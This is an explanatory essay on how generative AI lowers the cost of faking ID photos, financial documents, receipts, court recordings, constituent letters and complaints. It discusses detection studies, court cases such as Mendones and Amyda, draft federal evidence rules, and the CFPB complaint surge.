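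A single forged ballot gains almost nothing, so anyone trying to change a result needs many of them. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. If someone had tried to reverse that result with 11,780 forged ballots, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of detection, the chance of them all going undetected would have been less than one in 100,000.

There appears to be no documented case of AI-assisted postal-ballot forgery. However, Kohler and Clark (2026) report in *FBI Has Looked at Using Questionable AI Tech to Review Signatures* that the FBI explored using AI to look for forged signatures on ballot envelopes seized from Fulton County, Georgia, more than five years after the election. Internal communications suggested that the bureau was comparing each envelope with only one other signature. Experts told the reporters that this makes discrepancies significantly more likely,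 since one sample can't show how much a person's signature normally varies. Across 100,000 genuine envelopes, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 1,000 apparent forgeries.

### Photographs of identity documents

A bank that opens accounts online never handles the customer's passport. The applicant typically photographs it and takes a selfie, and software reads the document and compares the two faces. This works against someone using a stolen passport, because their face won't match the photo. It works less well against someone who has invented the customer, because they supply both pictures and can put the same invented face in each.

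In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023, including AI-generated or altered images of driving licences and passports (FinCEN, 2024). Criminals had used these images to open accounts, which they then used to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert gave no total and described the identities only as "suspected" to be AI-made, so it established that banks were seeing the method but not how common it was.

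According to FinCEN, banks often caught these fakes when they reviewed the application a second time. A reverse image search might find the customer's face in an online gallery of AI-generated people. Sometimes banks noticed suspicious account activity, such as money leaving as soon as it arrived. FinCEN recommended asking customers to appear on live audio or video. Fraudsters may claim repeated technical problems or use a webcam plugin to play a video they made earlier. Some can generate a response on the spot, though it may contain inconsistencies.

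A physical identity document is much harder to fake than a photograph of one. A modern passport or identity card may have laser engraving, tiny text, and holograms or inks that change as it moves, and many also contain a chip. Designers chose these features because they are difficult to manufacture. Someone uploading a photograph only has to produce an image that looks about right.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reports that AI models reproduced the layout and colours of a document but smoothed out its security patterns, distorted the tiny text and made engraved portraits look like digital photographs. The finding rests on one expert's inspection of selected examples, and the paper did not measure a detection rate. Blurring or heavy compression removes the same details from a photograph of a genuine document, so an examiner may be unable to tell it from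 a forgery. A bank that accepts poor photographs, perhaps to avoid annoying customers with old phones, loses much of the document's protection.

The paper cites advice that Singapore's financial regulator issued in September 2025, which included asking the customer for a short video of the document being tilted, so that a forger has to reproduce a hologram in motion. Reading the passport's chip with a phone is more secure, because the issuing government has digitally signed the data on it, and a forger can't copy that signature onto a different name or portrait. The bank still relies on the selfie to check that the person holding the phone is the person in the passport.

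### Bank statements and pay slips

Many documents have no security printing. Mortgage lenders look at bank statements, pay slips and tax forms, which often arrive as PDF files. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replace the name, address and account details in 47 genuine files while keeping the original fonts and layout. This produced 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants. Three people with loan review experience each checked one applicant's files without knowing they had been altered.

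In 14 of their 132 judgements, the reviewers identified real evidence of the forgery. In all 14, the evidence was mismatched numbers, such as an account number that changed between two parts of a statement. Reviewers also complained that some transactions looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. They found no real evidence in the 31 files without mismatched numbers.

The experiment was small, it included no genuine files for comparison, and several of its authors are linked to Scam.ai, a company that sells fake-detection tools. Each reviewer earned $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 documents, so a lender's own staff might take more care. Still, the only evidence the reviewers found came from mistakes that a more careful forger would correct. Ren and colleagues suggest checking with an independent source, such as the bank or employer that issued the document.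 That method doesn't depend on the forger making mistakes.

### Receipts and damage photographs

A receipt is even easier to fake, and an employer may not look at it closely. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it detected in March 2025. By November 2025, ICAEW, a British accountancy body, was citing an AppZen figure of 14%, and by mid-May 2026 the share had reached 70.8%, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. These vendor figures don't measure how many fake receipts people make. Fraudsters previously used templates, and some have presumably just switched to AI. AppZen's co-founder said that fakes were still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

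Surveys by Emburse, another expense-software company, give a very different impression. In one, 40% of workers said they had made fake receipts with AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI*). In the UK, 29% admitted to using AI to generate or alter receipts (Emburse, 2026, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*). Both impressions could be roughly right if most of these people did it once or twice among hundreds of honest claims. But Emburse, like AppZen, has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

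Fake receipts are often for small sums. In one case AppZen described, an employee submitted 45, averaging just under $50 each. Many companies approve claims of that size automatically, so the only check on the receipt may be software that reads the date and the total.

When someone does look, the results depend heavily on the test. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones to 30 people and five AI models. This group also has links to Scam.ai.

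| Reviewer | AI receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

The people only rated how realistic each receipt looked, and the researchers counted a low rating as a flag. The best models did better largely because they checked the arithmetic. Claude reported that the prices didn't add up to the subtotal on 97.2% of the AI receipts. A forger can correct the sums with a calculator, and image generators will probably make fewer such mistakes as they improve. If only one receipt in 1,000 is fake, Claude would flag about 70 real receipts for every fake it caught.

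People who are looking for fakes may become too suspicious. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic 51.3% of the time, often because of creases, warping or crooked text, which are normal on a receipt that has been in someone's pocket.

An altered receipt is harder to spot than an invented one. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to change details such as totals and dates in more than 3,000 documents, and people identified the fakes only 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. Older detection tools struggled with this model, but newer software does better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on GPT-Image-2 images, but a lower average score, 78.7 out of 100, on tests of tampered documents. One practitioner told ICAEW that no AI-generated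 receipt had yet fooled them, although any that had would have passed as an ordinary expense.

Insurers have a similar problem with photographs of damage, since an image editor can add a crack to a windscreen or a dent to a door. The insurer can send someone to inspect the car, but for a small claim the visit may cost more than the repair. Employers can check receipts more cheaply when staff pay with a company card, by comparing each receipt with the payment record they get directly from the card provider. An invented purchase won't be in that record. For cash purchases, the receipt may be the only record.

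## Recordings as evidence in court

An employer may approve a fake receipt without anyone looking at it, but a recording offered in court gets more scrutiny because the opposing party usually wants it excluded. Courts have long relied on this scrutiny, so they admit most recordings with little proof that they are genuine and leave the opposing party to point out any faults and the jury to decide what to believe.

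Before a jury can see or hear a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine (quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, 2025). The judge doesn't have to be convinced. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is genuine but accepts that a reasonable jury could put the chance above 50%, the recording goes to the jury under Rule 901(a). Testimony from one person who knows what the recording shows can be enough to authenticate it.

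Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules of evidence, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

A low standard for authenticating recordings made sense when convincing fakes were rare. Suppose parties offer 10,000 recordings, two of them fake, and courts require a $3,000 expert report on each recording. The reports would cost $30 million, or $15 million per fake, even if the experts never made a mistake. If 200 of the recordings were fake, the cost would fall to $150,000 per fake. A strict test becomes better value as fakes become more common, although most of the parties paying for it would still be honest.

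Courts also relied on witnesses to authenticate recordings, and easily made fakes weaken that testimony. A woman who testified that she recognised her brother's voice on a tape was giving good evidence when hardly anyone else could produce that voice. Now that anyone can clone a voice, she may be honest and still be wrong. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, said that fake evidence was not new, but that so many people had never before been able to make it so convincing.

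### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In March 2025, plaintiffs representing themselves in a California housing dispute asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos that appeared to show witnesses testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had used generative AI to create or alter nine of the exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today (2025).

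Three exhibits appeared to show the same woman, Geri Haas, so the judge could compare them. One looked like a real conversation. In an order quoted by EDRM, the judge wrote that in the other two, Haas's face had no expression and the video looped. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, she also found the speech monotone, with odd word choices and without the normal pauses. The mouth didn't match the words. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that hardly moved apart from its lips, then a sudden cut after which the movements repeated. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* also mentions the metadata, the technical information that a device or program stores with a file.

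At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or she couldn't contact them. The judge then ordered the plaintiffs to explain why the case should not end. On 9 September 2025 the judge dismissed it with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claim again.

Futurism describes the case as possibly one of the first in which someone submitted a deepfake as genuine evidence, or at least one of the first in which someone got caught. Most of the signs that gave the videos away were faults in their quality. Better software could have given Haas a livelier face and matched her lips to the words, and the judge might then have had no reason to look further. It still couldn't have produced a living witness for the court to question, so even a convincing video deserves particular suspicion when it is offered in place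 of a witness.

Dismissal also deters plaintiffs with strong cases more than those with weak ones, because a forger loses whatever the claim was worth. A plaintiff whose case was going to fail anyway loses very little and has more reason to forge evidence.

### Prosecuting the person who made the fake

Criminal penalties could make up for that weakness if prosecutors can win convictions. New Hampshire made it a felony, from January 2025, to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm them. The law, published in the New Hampshire General Court's *TITLE LXII*, exempts satire. It also creates a second felony for deepfakes that lead to the arrest of the person depicted, and makes the offender pay for that person's defence.

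Jaxen Cole, who was known for posting motorcycle stunts on social media, was the first person prosecuted under this law. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, prosecutors accused Cole of posting video from a police officer's body camera with the officer's voice altered, so that the officer seemed to say things he hadn't said. The footage apparently came from Cole's own arrest. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer said the video was constitutionally protected satire or parody. In September 2026 a jury found Cole not guilty on both counts (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

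Given the defence that Cole's lawyer described, the prosecution may have had more trouble proving that Cole meant to harm the officer than proving that the video was a deepfake. This is a guess, because a jury doesn't have to explain an acquittal. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) instead treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI generated something. That may not have been the main difficulty here, because the police had the original footage to compare with Cole's version, and the newspaper's summary of the law defines a deepfake as any digital alteration of this kind, whether or not AI was involved.

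Another New Hampshire jury had already acquitted Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden calls. He admitted organising them, but the jury cleared him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In both cases the authorities had a named suspect, which they often lack when a fake is anonymous, and still did not get a conviction. Kramer's fine shows that a penalty can follow without one, but these two trials would do little to deter someone weighing the risk of prison.

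### Genuine recordings and the liar's dividend

Easily made fakes also help people who want to discredit genuine recordings. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes are easy to make. Saying "that's a deepfake" takes no effort, and a guilty defendant can say it as easily as an innocent one. In signalling terms, the bare claim pools guilty and innocent defendants, so a court learns almost nothing from it.

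The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with such a claim in *State v. Amyda* in October 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. According to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and her own body, and she identified the defendant by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and couldn't trace the file's history.

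The court held that the victim's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video. The defence had argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The victim was asleep, and the person holding the camera was unlikely to testify voluntarily. The defence's rule would exclude recordings of many crimes committed in private.

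The defence also objected that the video was a copy. Iowa courts generally accept copies unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The defendant's lawyer tried to raise one by pointing to well-known deepfakes, but he had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fakes were a growing risk, but held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question and upheld the conviction. FindLaw groups the lower appeal court's similar decision in January with *Mooney v. State*, a 2024 ruling by Maryland's highest court, and describes the courts as taking a moderate approach to deepfake challenges.

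New York's highest court was much more willing to doubt a video. *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, concerned recordings from a hacked security camera. A family court had relied heavily on them in finding that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse. An intermediate appeals court agreed that the recordings were admissible and said any uncertainty about them affected only how much weight they deserved. The highest court reversed that decision 4–3, according to the law firm Pryor Cashman.

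The majority was troubled by the strange way the clips had come to light and by the long gap between their creation and recovery. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* reports that the majority also commented on deepfakes more generally, saying that it is now more suspect to authenticate a video by matching its details to what a witness has seen in person. A fake clip could depict a real room accurately.

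The two courts had different facts, but they also disagree about what matching details prove. That depends on who could have known the details. A stranger inventing a video wouldn't know about a tattoo or the layout of someone's bedroom, but a former partner with a phone full of photographs would, and could give those photographs to an AI model. New York's approach protects better against forgers who know the person, but it also makes it easier to exclude genuine recordings whose history nobody can reconstruct, such as the *Amyda* video.

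In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow*, a man accused of assaulting a police officer questioned the authenticity of the video evidence, according to CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026). The officer's body camera and car camera had both recorded the encounter. A forger would have had to fabricate two consistent views of the same events, which is a good reason for courts to value a second recording.

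Jurors may distrust recordings even if no lawyer encourages them to. In the speech experiment described earlier, people had become worse at recognising genuine recordings. They heard only short clips, whereas jurors would have other evidence to help them. But growing distrust of genuine recordings makes a false denial more believable.

Judges can limit how far lawyers exploit this distrust, and Furman's committee cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told jurors without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant lost the judgment it had won. Such rulings restrict what lawyers say or show in court, but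 they can't do much about the doubts a juror brings after a year of watching AI videos.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The federal committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901 for deepfake disputes. It would work in two steps.

A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Rule 901(a) sets about the same low bar for the party offering the exhibit. The committee reasons that a party shouldn't have to prove the authenticity of every video just because fakes exist.

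If the challenger meets that requirement, the burden shifts to the proponent to show the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The judge decides that question directly, instead of asking whether a reasonable jury could find the exhibit authentic. The judge who saw a 40% chance that the recording was genuine, and had to admit it under Rule 901(a), would now have to exclude it.

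The proponent would usually need more than a witness who recognises the recording. The committee explains in its note that such a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial, so that the proponent has time to respond. The rule would also cover items that courts now accept without supporting testimony, such as newspapers.

A builder might sue a homeowner for $6,000 of extra work and offer a voicemail in which the homeowner seems to approve the work. If the builder testifies that she received the message and knows his voice, the judge would probably admit the voicemail under Rule 901(a). The homeowner could then tell the jury that he never left it.

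Under the draft, pointing out that anyone can clone a voice would still not help the homeowner. But suppose his phone company's records show no call to the builder that day. A reasonable person could conclude from those records that the voicemail was fake, so the builder would have to convince the judge that it was probably real. Recognising his voice would no longer be enough. She might produce an email in which he mentioned the message, or get her own phone company to confirm that the call arrived. It would also help if the device had cryptographically signed the recording when it was made. If the judge still thought the voicemail was equally likely to be real or fake, the judge would exclude it, although the builder could try to prove the agreement in other ways.

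Suppose the voicemail is fake, but the homeowner really did call the builder that day about something else. The phone records wouldn't help him. He could pay a forensic expert, but if the expert charged $5,000, he would spend nearly as much as the builder is claiming. He could also swear that he never said those words. The draft doesn't make clear whether his sworn denial would be enough for the first step. If it would, most parties could get an inquiry just by denying the recording under oath. If not, the rule would give the least help to people facing the most convincing fakes.

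The draft has other gaps. It applies when a party challenges an exhibit, but the suspicion in *Mendones* came from the judge's own review. It is also limited to generative AI, so a recording spliced by hand would remain under the low standard, even if it was just as misleading. A challenger would therefore have to show both that the exhibit was fake and what kind of tool the forger had used. The committee has asked for views on whether the rule should cover all AI, but that change would still leave out recordings spliced by hand.

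### When everyone knows it is AI

A court can also have trouble with AI material that nobody claims is real. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage incident in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother spoke to Horcasitas. She had written the script, which expressed forgiveness and said the two men could have been friends in another life.

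Neither the defence nor the judge objected. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI." He told the family that although they had wanted the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". He then imposed the maximum sentence of 10.5 years.

On appeal, the state and the victims argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was like any other video shown at such a hearing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, and on 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the video's genuine footage of Pelkey. The court objected to the artificial part because it presented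 the sister's imagined statements as if they came from him, and telling everyone that the video was artificial did not fix this.

The court compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case of a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the limit, but they recorded something that had happened. The court concluded that the AI video "crossed that line" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

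The harm is hard to trace, since the video expressed forgiveness, yet the judge imposed the harshest sentence available. The appeal court couldn't say exactly how the video had affected the outcome. It relied on the judge's own comments, including that he found the video "genuine". Wales told Gault that the judge had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. The same judge will decide the new sentence, and Wales, who wrote the script for her brother's AI likeness, is prepared to read it aloud herself.

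The committee has drafted a separate rule, Rule 707, for evidence that a party admits came from AI. It concerns the reliability of that evidence rather than its authenticity. If a police department says that its software matched a suspect's face to a security video, for example, everyone may agree that the software produced the match but disagree about whether the match is right.

In federal court, Rule 702 requires a party offering an expert's opinion to show that it is reliable. But a party might avoid that test by presenting AI output through an employee who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. It would apply to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, when no expert testifies to explain it. The party offering the output would have to show that it would help the jury, that it was based on enough data, and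 that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case.

The party using the AI would carry this burden from the start, whereas draft Rule 901(c) requires the challenger to produce evidence first. The difference is sensible because the party offering an AI result chose to use the system and can be expected to justify it, while someone offering an ordinary video may have had nothing to do with AI.

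The current draft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the training data represented the people involved in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. The committee accepts that sometimes nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer, and it would expect judges to exclude most evidence from such systems. A party could still get it admitted by showing how the developers trained the system and how rarely it makes mistakes.

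Neither draft would have helped with the *Horcasitas* video. Wales never claimed it was a real recording, and it contained no expert opinion to test. She also played it after the verdict, at a hearing without a jury.

### Whether to act now

The committee decided in May 2025 to keep draft Rule 901(c) in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A year later it decided to keep waiting. Despite the commentary about deepfakes, it knew of few examples of courts dealing with them. In a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only fifteen respondents said they had faced deepfake issues. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) puts the size of the survey at nearly 1,000 judges, so about 1.5% of them reported such issues.

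A reasonable case for waiting is that the technology changes faster than the rules can, so a rule written for today's fakes might fit later ones poorly. Lawyers would also have to spend time arguing over what the new rule meant. The committee hopes that having a finished text ready will let it respond quickly if it concludes that the existing rules are inadequate.

The survey is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because judges can report only the fakes that they or the lawyers noticed. It also covered only federal judges, while *Mendones*, *Amyda*, *Matter of M.S.* and *Horcasitas* were all in state courts. Although few of the judges had encountered the problem, a majority favoured a rule, according to Mondaq.

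Having a draft ready may save less time than the committee hopes. In June 2025, its supervising body approved publication of a modest change to Rule 609, which deals with witnesses' criminal records. The committee did not recommend final approval until May 2026, and further stages still remained. Rule 901(c) has not started this process, although the committee had worked on it over six meetings, according to the agenda book from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). If convincing fakes suddenly became common tomorrow, courts would probably have to manage without the rule for at least a year.

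Grimm, who proposed an earlier version of Rule 901(c) with the law professor Maura Grossman, told Law360 in 2024 that courts were right to be careful but that some change was necessary. Another critic, Rebecca Delfino, wants judges rather than juries to decide whether a disputed item is authentic. The committee's draft would partly do this, because the judge would have to be persuaded once a challenger had produced evidence. Otherwise, a jury would still decide.

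People who commented on draft Rule 707 also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. A few said there was none yet and the committee should wait to see how AI develops. Many others, including the civil liberties group ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, said AI output was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. According to LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". Publishing the draft evidently helped improve it, which is an argument for publishing Rule 901(c) as well, even if the committee is in no hurry to adopt it.

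The committee scheduled a symposium with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether either rule is necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. Neither rule could take effect immediately after the symposium, because the revised Rule 707 would need a second round of public comment and Rule 901(c) hasn't yet had its first.

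States can act separately from the federal committee. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft" in January 2025, seven months before the federal committee published its first Rule 707. New York has in effect raised its standard for some videos through *Matter of M.S.*, without a new rule. New Hampshire's law punishes people who make or use harmful deepfakes, but it doesn't govern whether a disputed recording is admissible.

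Training could begin without any change to the rules. In a report described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), 20 experts recommended specialised training for judges and jurors, covering both outright fakes and genuine footage enhanced with AI. Teaching jurors to look for a stiff face and a looping video would prepare them for a fake like the one in *Mendones*, but it may also make them more inclined to trust a fake that has neither.

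## Letters to legislators and complaints to public bodies

Legislators want to know how strongly their constituents hold an opinion as well as how many hold it, because people who care a lot are more likely to vote on it. A personal letter that took an evening to write was good evidence of strong feeling. A form letter took a minute to sign, so a thousand of them mainly showed that somebody had organised a campaign.

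The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises offices in the US Congress, surveyed congressional staff several times before ChatGPT came out about what influences members. Staff ranked visits from constituents near the top, and said that individually written messages influenced an undecided member much more than form messages did. They rated individual emails about as highly as individual paper letters, so the work of writing a message seems to have mattered more to them than the handwriting.

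By then, companies such as Handwrytten were already using robots that hold real pens to write letters for a few dollars each. The robots only copy out a text, which an LLM can now write. At $3 a letter, 10,000 letters would still cost a campaign $30,000, so a handwritten letter is still evidence that someone spent $3, while a personal email is no longer evidence of even that much.

LLMs also remove the repeated wording that used to reveal fake campaigns. In Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that such repetition exposed a large number of fake comments sent to a US regulator in 2017.

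### The Kreps and Kriner experiment

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written emails differently. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest. The emails covered guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

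The researchers wrote letters on the six issues and used them to train GPT-3, which then wrote hundreds of left-wing and right-wing letters, as they explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, an essay reposted by nhac.vn. They sent human and AI letters to legislators at random and compared how often each kind got a reply. Offices would presumably be less likely to answer an email they recognised as machine-written.

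Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that reply rates differed by only about 2 percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the six issues. With about 16,000 emails of each kind, chance would rarely produce a 2-point gap, so offices probably did respond to something in the text. The results for single issues are less precise. If the emails were spread evenly, each issue had about 2,700 of each kind, too few to reliably detect a real gap of a point or two.

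A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the email. Staff who suspect a machine may answer anyway, since ignoring a real voter is worse than sending a standard letter to a fake one. A reply also doesn't mean the legislator read the message or gave it any weight. The experiment compared GPT-3 with students writing on assignment, rather than with constituents who had real grievances and personal details to include. And because each legislator received only a few emails, it didn't test what happens when thousands arrive at once.

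Newer models write much better than GPT-3, which would tend to close the gap, although staff are now also more alert to AI. Kreps and Kriner worry more that the balance of mail on an issue may become misleading, because anyone can generate messages that appear to come from constituents on either side. If legislators respond by discounting all personal messages, sincere writers lose influence too. Researchers on a project described by the Social Science Research Council plan to survey Americans on whether knowing about AI-written mail makes them less inclined to contact their representatives.

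### Paperwork as a price

Public bodies that deal with complaints and appeals usually have to consider each one, even if they doubt the writer's sincerity. Many charge nothing, but the effort of complaining tends to deter people with a small grievance or a poor chance of success, somewhat as a fee would.

Suppose a householder could get £300 back by appealing against a council tax band, but the appeal would take an evening that they value at £30. Appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could write and submit such an appeal for about 12p. At that price, the chance of success only has to be above one in 2,500. If many householders appealed at those odds, they could overwhelm the council without lying.

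Effort is a poor way to ration a service, because the same task is far harder for some people than for others. An appeal may be mildly tedious for someone who writes official letters for a living but impossible for someone with little English or a serious illness. The paperwork therefore keeps out some strong cases along with the weak ones.

### The fivefold rise at the CFPB

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to financial companies and collects the companies' responses. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes a fivefold surge to ordinary people using AI to file complaints. The bureau's figures include a fivefold rise from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 figure below comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2023) and the others from the 2026 edition.

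| Year | Complaints received | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | +182% in two years |
| 2022 | 1,287,300 | +30% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | +29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | +92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | +108% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when complaints had already increased 3.7-fold in three years. Another three years of growth at that rate would have produced 4.7 million complaints in 2025, while growth at the 30% a year seen in 2022 would have produced 2.8 million. The 2025 total was therefore 1.9 to 3.8 million above the earlier trend, depending on which rate is used, and AI is only one possible reason.

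The timing of the rise in complaints doesn't fit a simple AI explanation either. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated statistically what share of complaint text LLMs had written or substantially modified. The share jumped to 15.3% by August 2023, yet complaints grew no faster that year than the year before. By August 2024 the share had risen only slightly, to 17.7%, but the number of complaints almost doubled in 2024. Even if 17.7% of all complaints in 2024 were AI-assisted and none of them would have been made without AI, the remaining 2.6 million would be 58% more than the total for 2023.

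*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023) reports a lower figure, 9.8% of complaints in March 2024, using a commercial AI detector with a strict threshold. Both estimates end before the increase in 2025, and Liang and colleagues note that better models may be harder to detect. Neither method would count complaints that people wrote themselves after learning from a chatbot that they could complain.

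The subjects of the complaints suggest that the increase has another cause. Complaints about credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers, rose 5.9-fold between 2022 and 2025, while all other complaints rose 2.7-fold. Credit reporting accounts for 90% of the total increase. An LLM can draft a complaint about a credit card as easily as one about a credit report, but credit repair firms charge clients to get negative entries removed from their reports, and social media influencers encourage their followers to file complaints. One submission can also name up to four companies, each counted as a separate complaint, and the bureau reports that people have been filing more complaints per session.

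The CFPB has blamed AI more in some places than in others. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) lists AI as a further complication alongside credit repair firms, influencers and repeat complainants. The 2026 annual report repeats that list, but its section on reform also says that LLMs and AI agents "empower bad actors" to flood the system.

Companies returned about 469,800 of the 2025 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them. A single credit reporting agency made more than 90% of those returns, so the figure depends heavily on one company's judgement. Companies reported granting non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40% of credit reporting complaints, compared with 38% in 2022. If most of the new complaints were baseless, that share should have fallen sharply. However, the CFPB says companies have used different definitions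 of this kind of relief, and an agency may sometimes find it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to investigate it. The increase in complaints is real, but the available evidence doesn't show whether AI caused most of it or whether most of the people complaining were honest.

### What the bureau did next

In February 2026 the bureau began showing people warning notices before they complained. The notices tell people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit reporting agency, according to NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), a press release from a consumer advocacy group. People must also agree to statements about their eligibility, which the group calls onerous and legally dubious.

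The bureau also made people who create online accounts verify an email address and a mobile number. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) called the reforms, announced in June, one of the most significant revisions since the system opened in 2011. Verification makes it harder to invent thousands of complainants, but it does much less to limit complaints from credit repair firms, whose clients are real people with their own phones.

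Former employees and consumer advocates say the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) seems to be discouraging complaints altogether, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The bureau says "fictitious claims" have overwhelmed the system, but it has also proposed cutting its complaints team to 40% below its size at the start of 2025, which would make it hard to keep up even if every complaint were genuine.

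### Tribunals, courts and councils

Similar reports have come from many other public bodies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or a credible outside source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In 58 of them, officials themselves blamed AI. In 87% of the cases, LLMs made the text easy to produce and people did the rest.

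The researchers included only cases where somebody had publicly blamed AI, so the collection can't show how common these surges are. They also say it doesn't support causal claims. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

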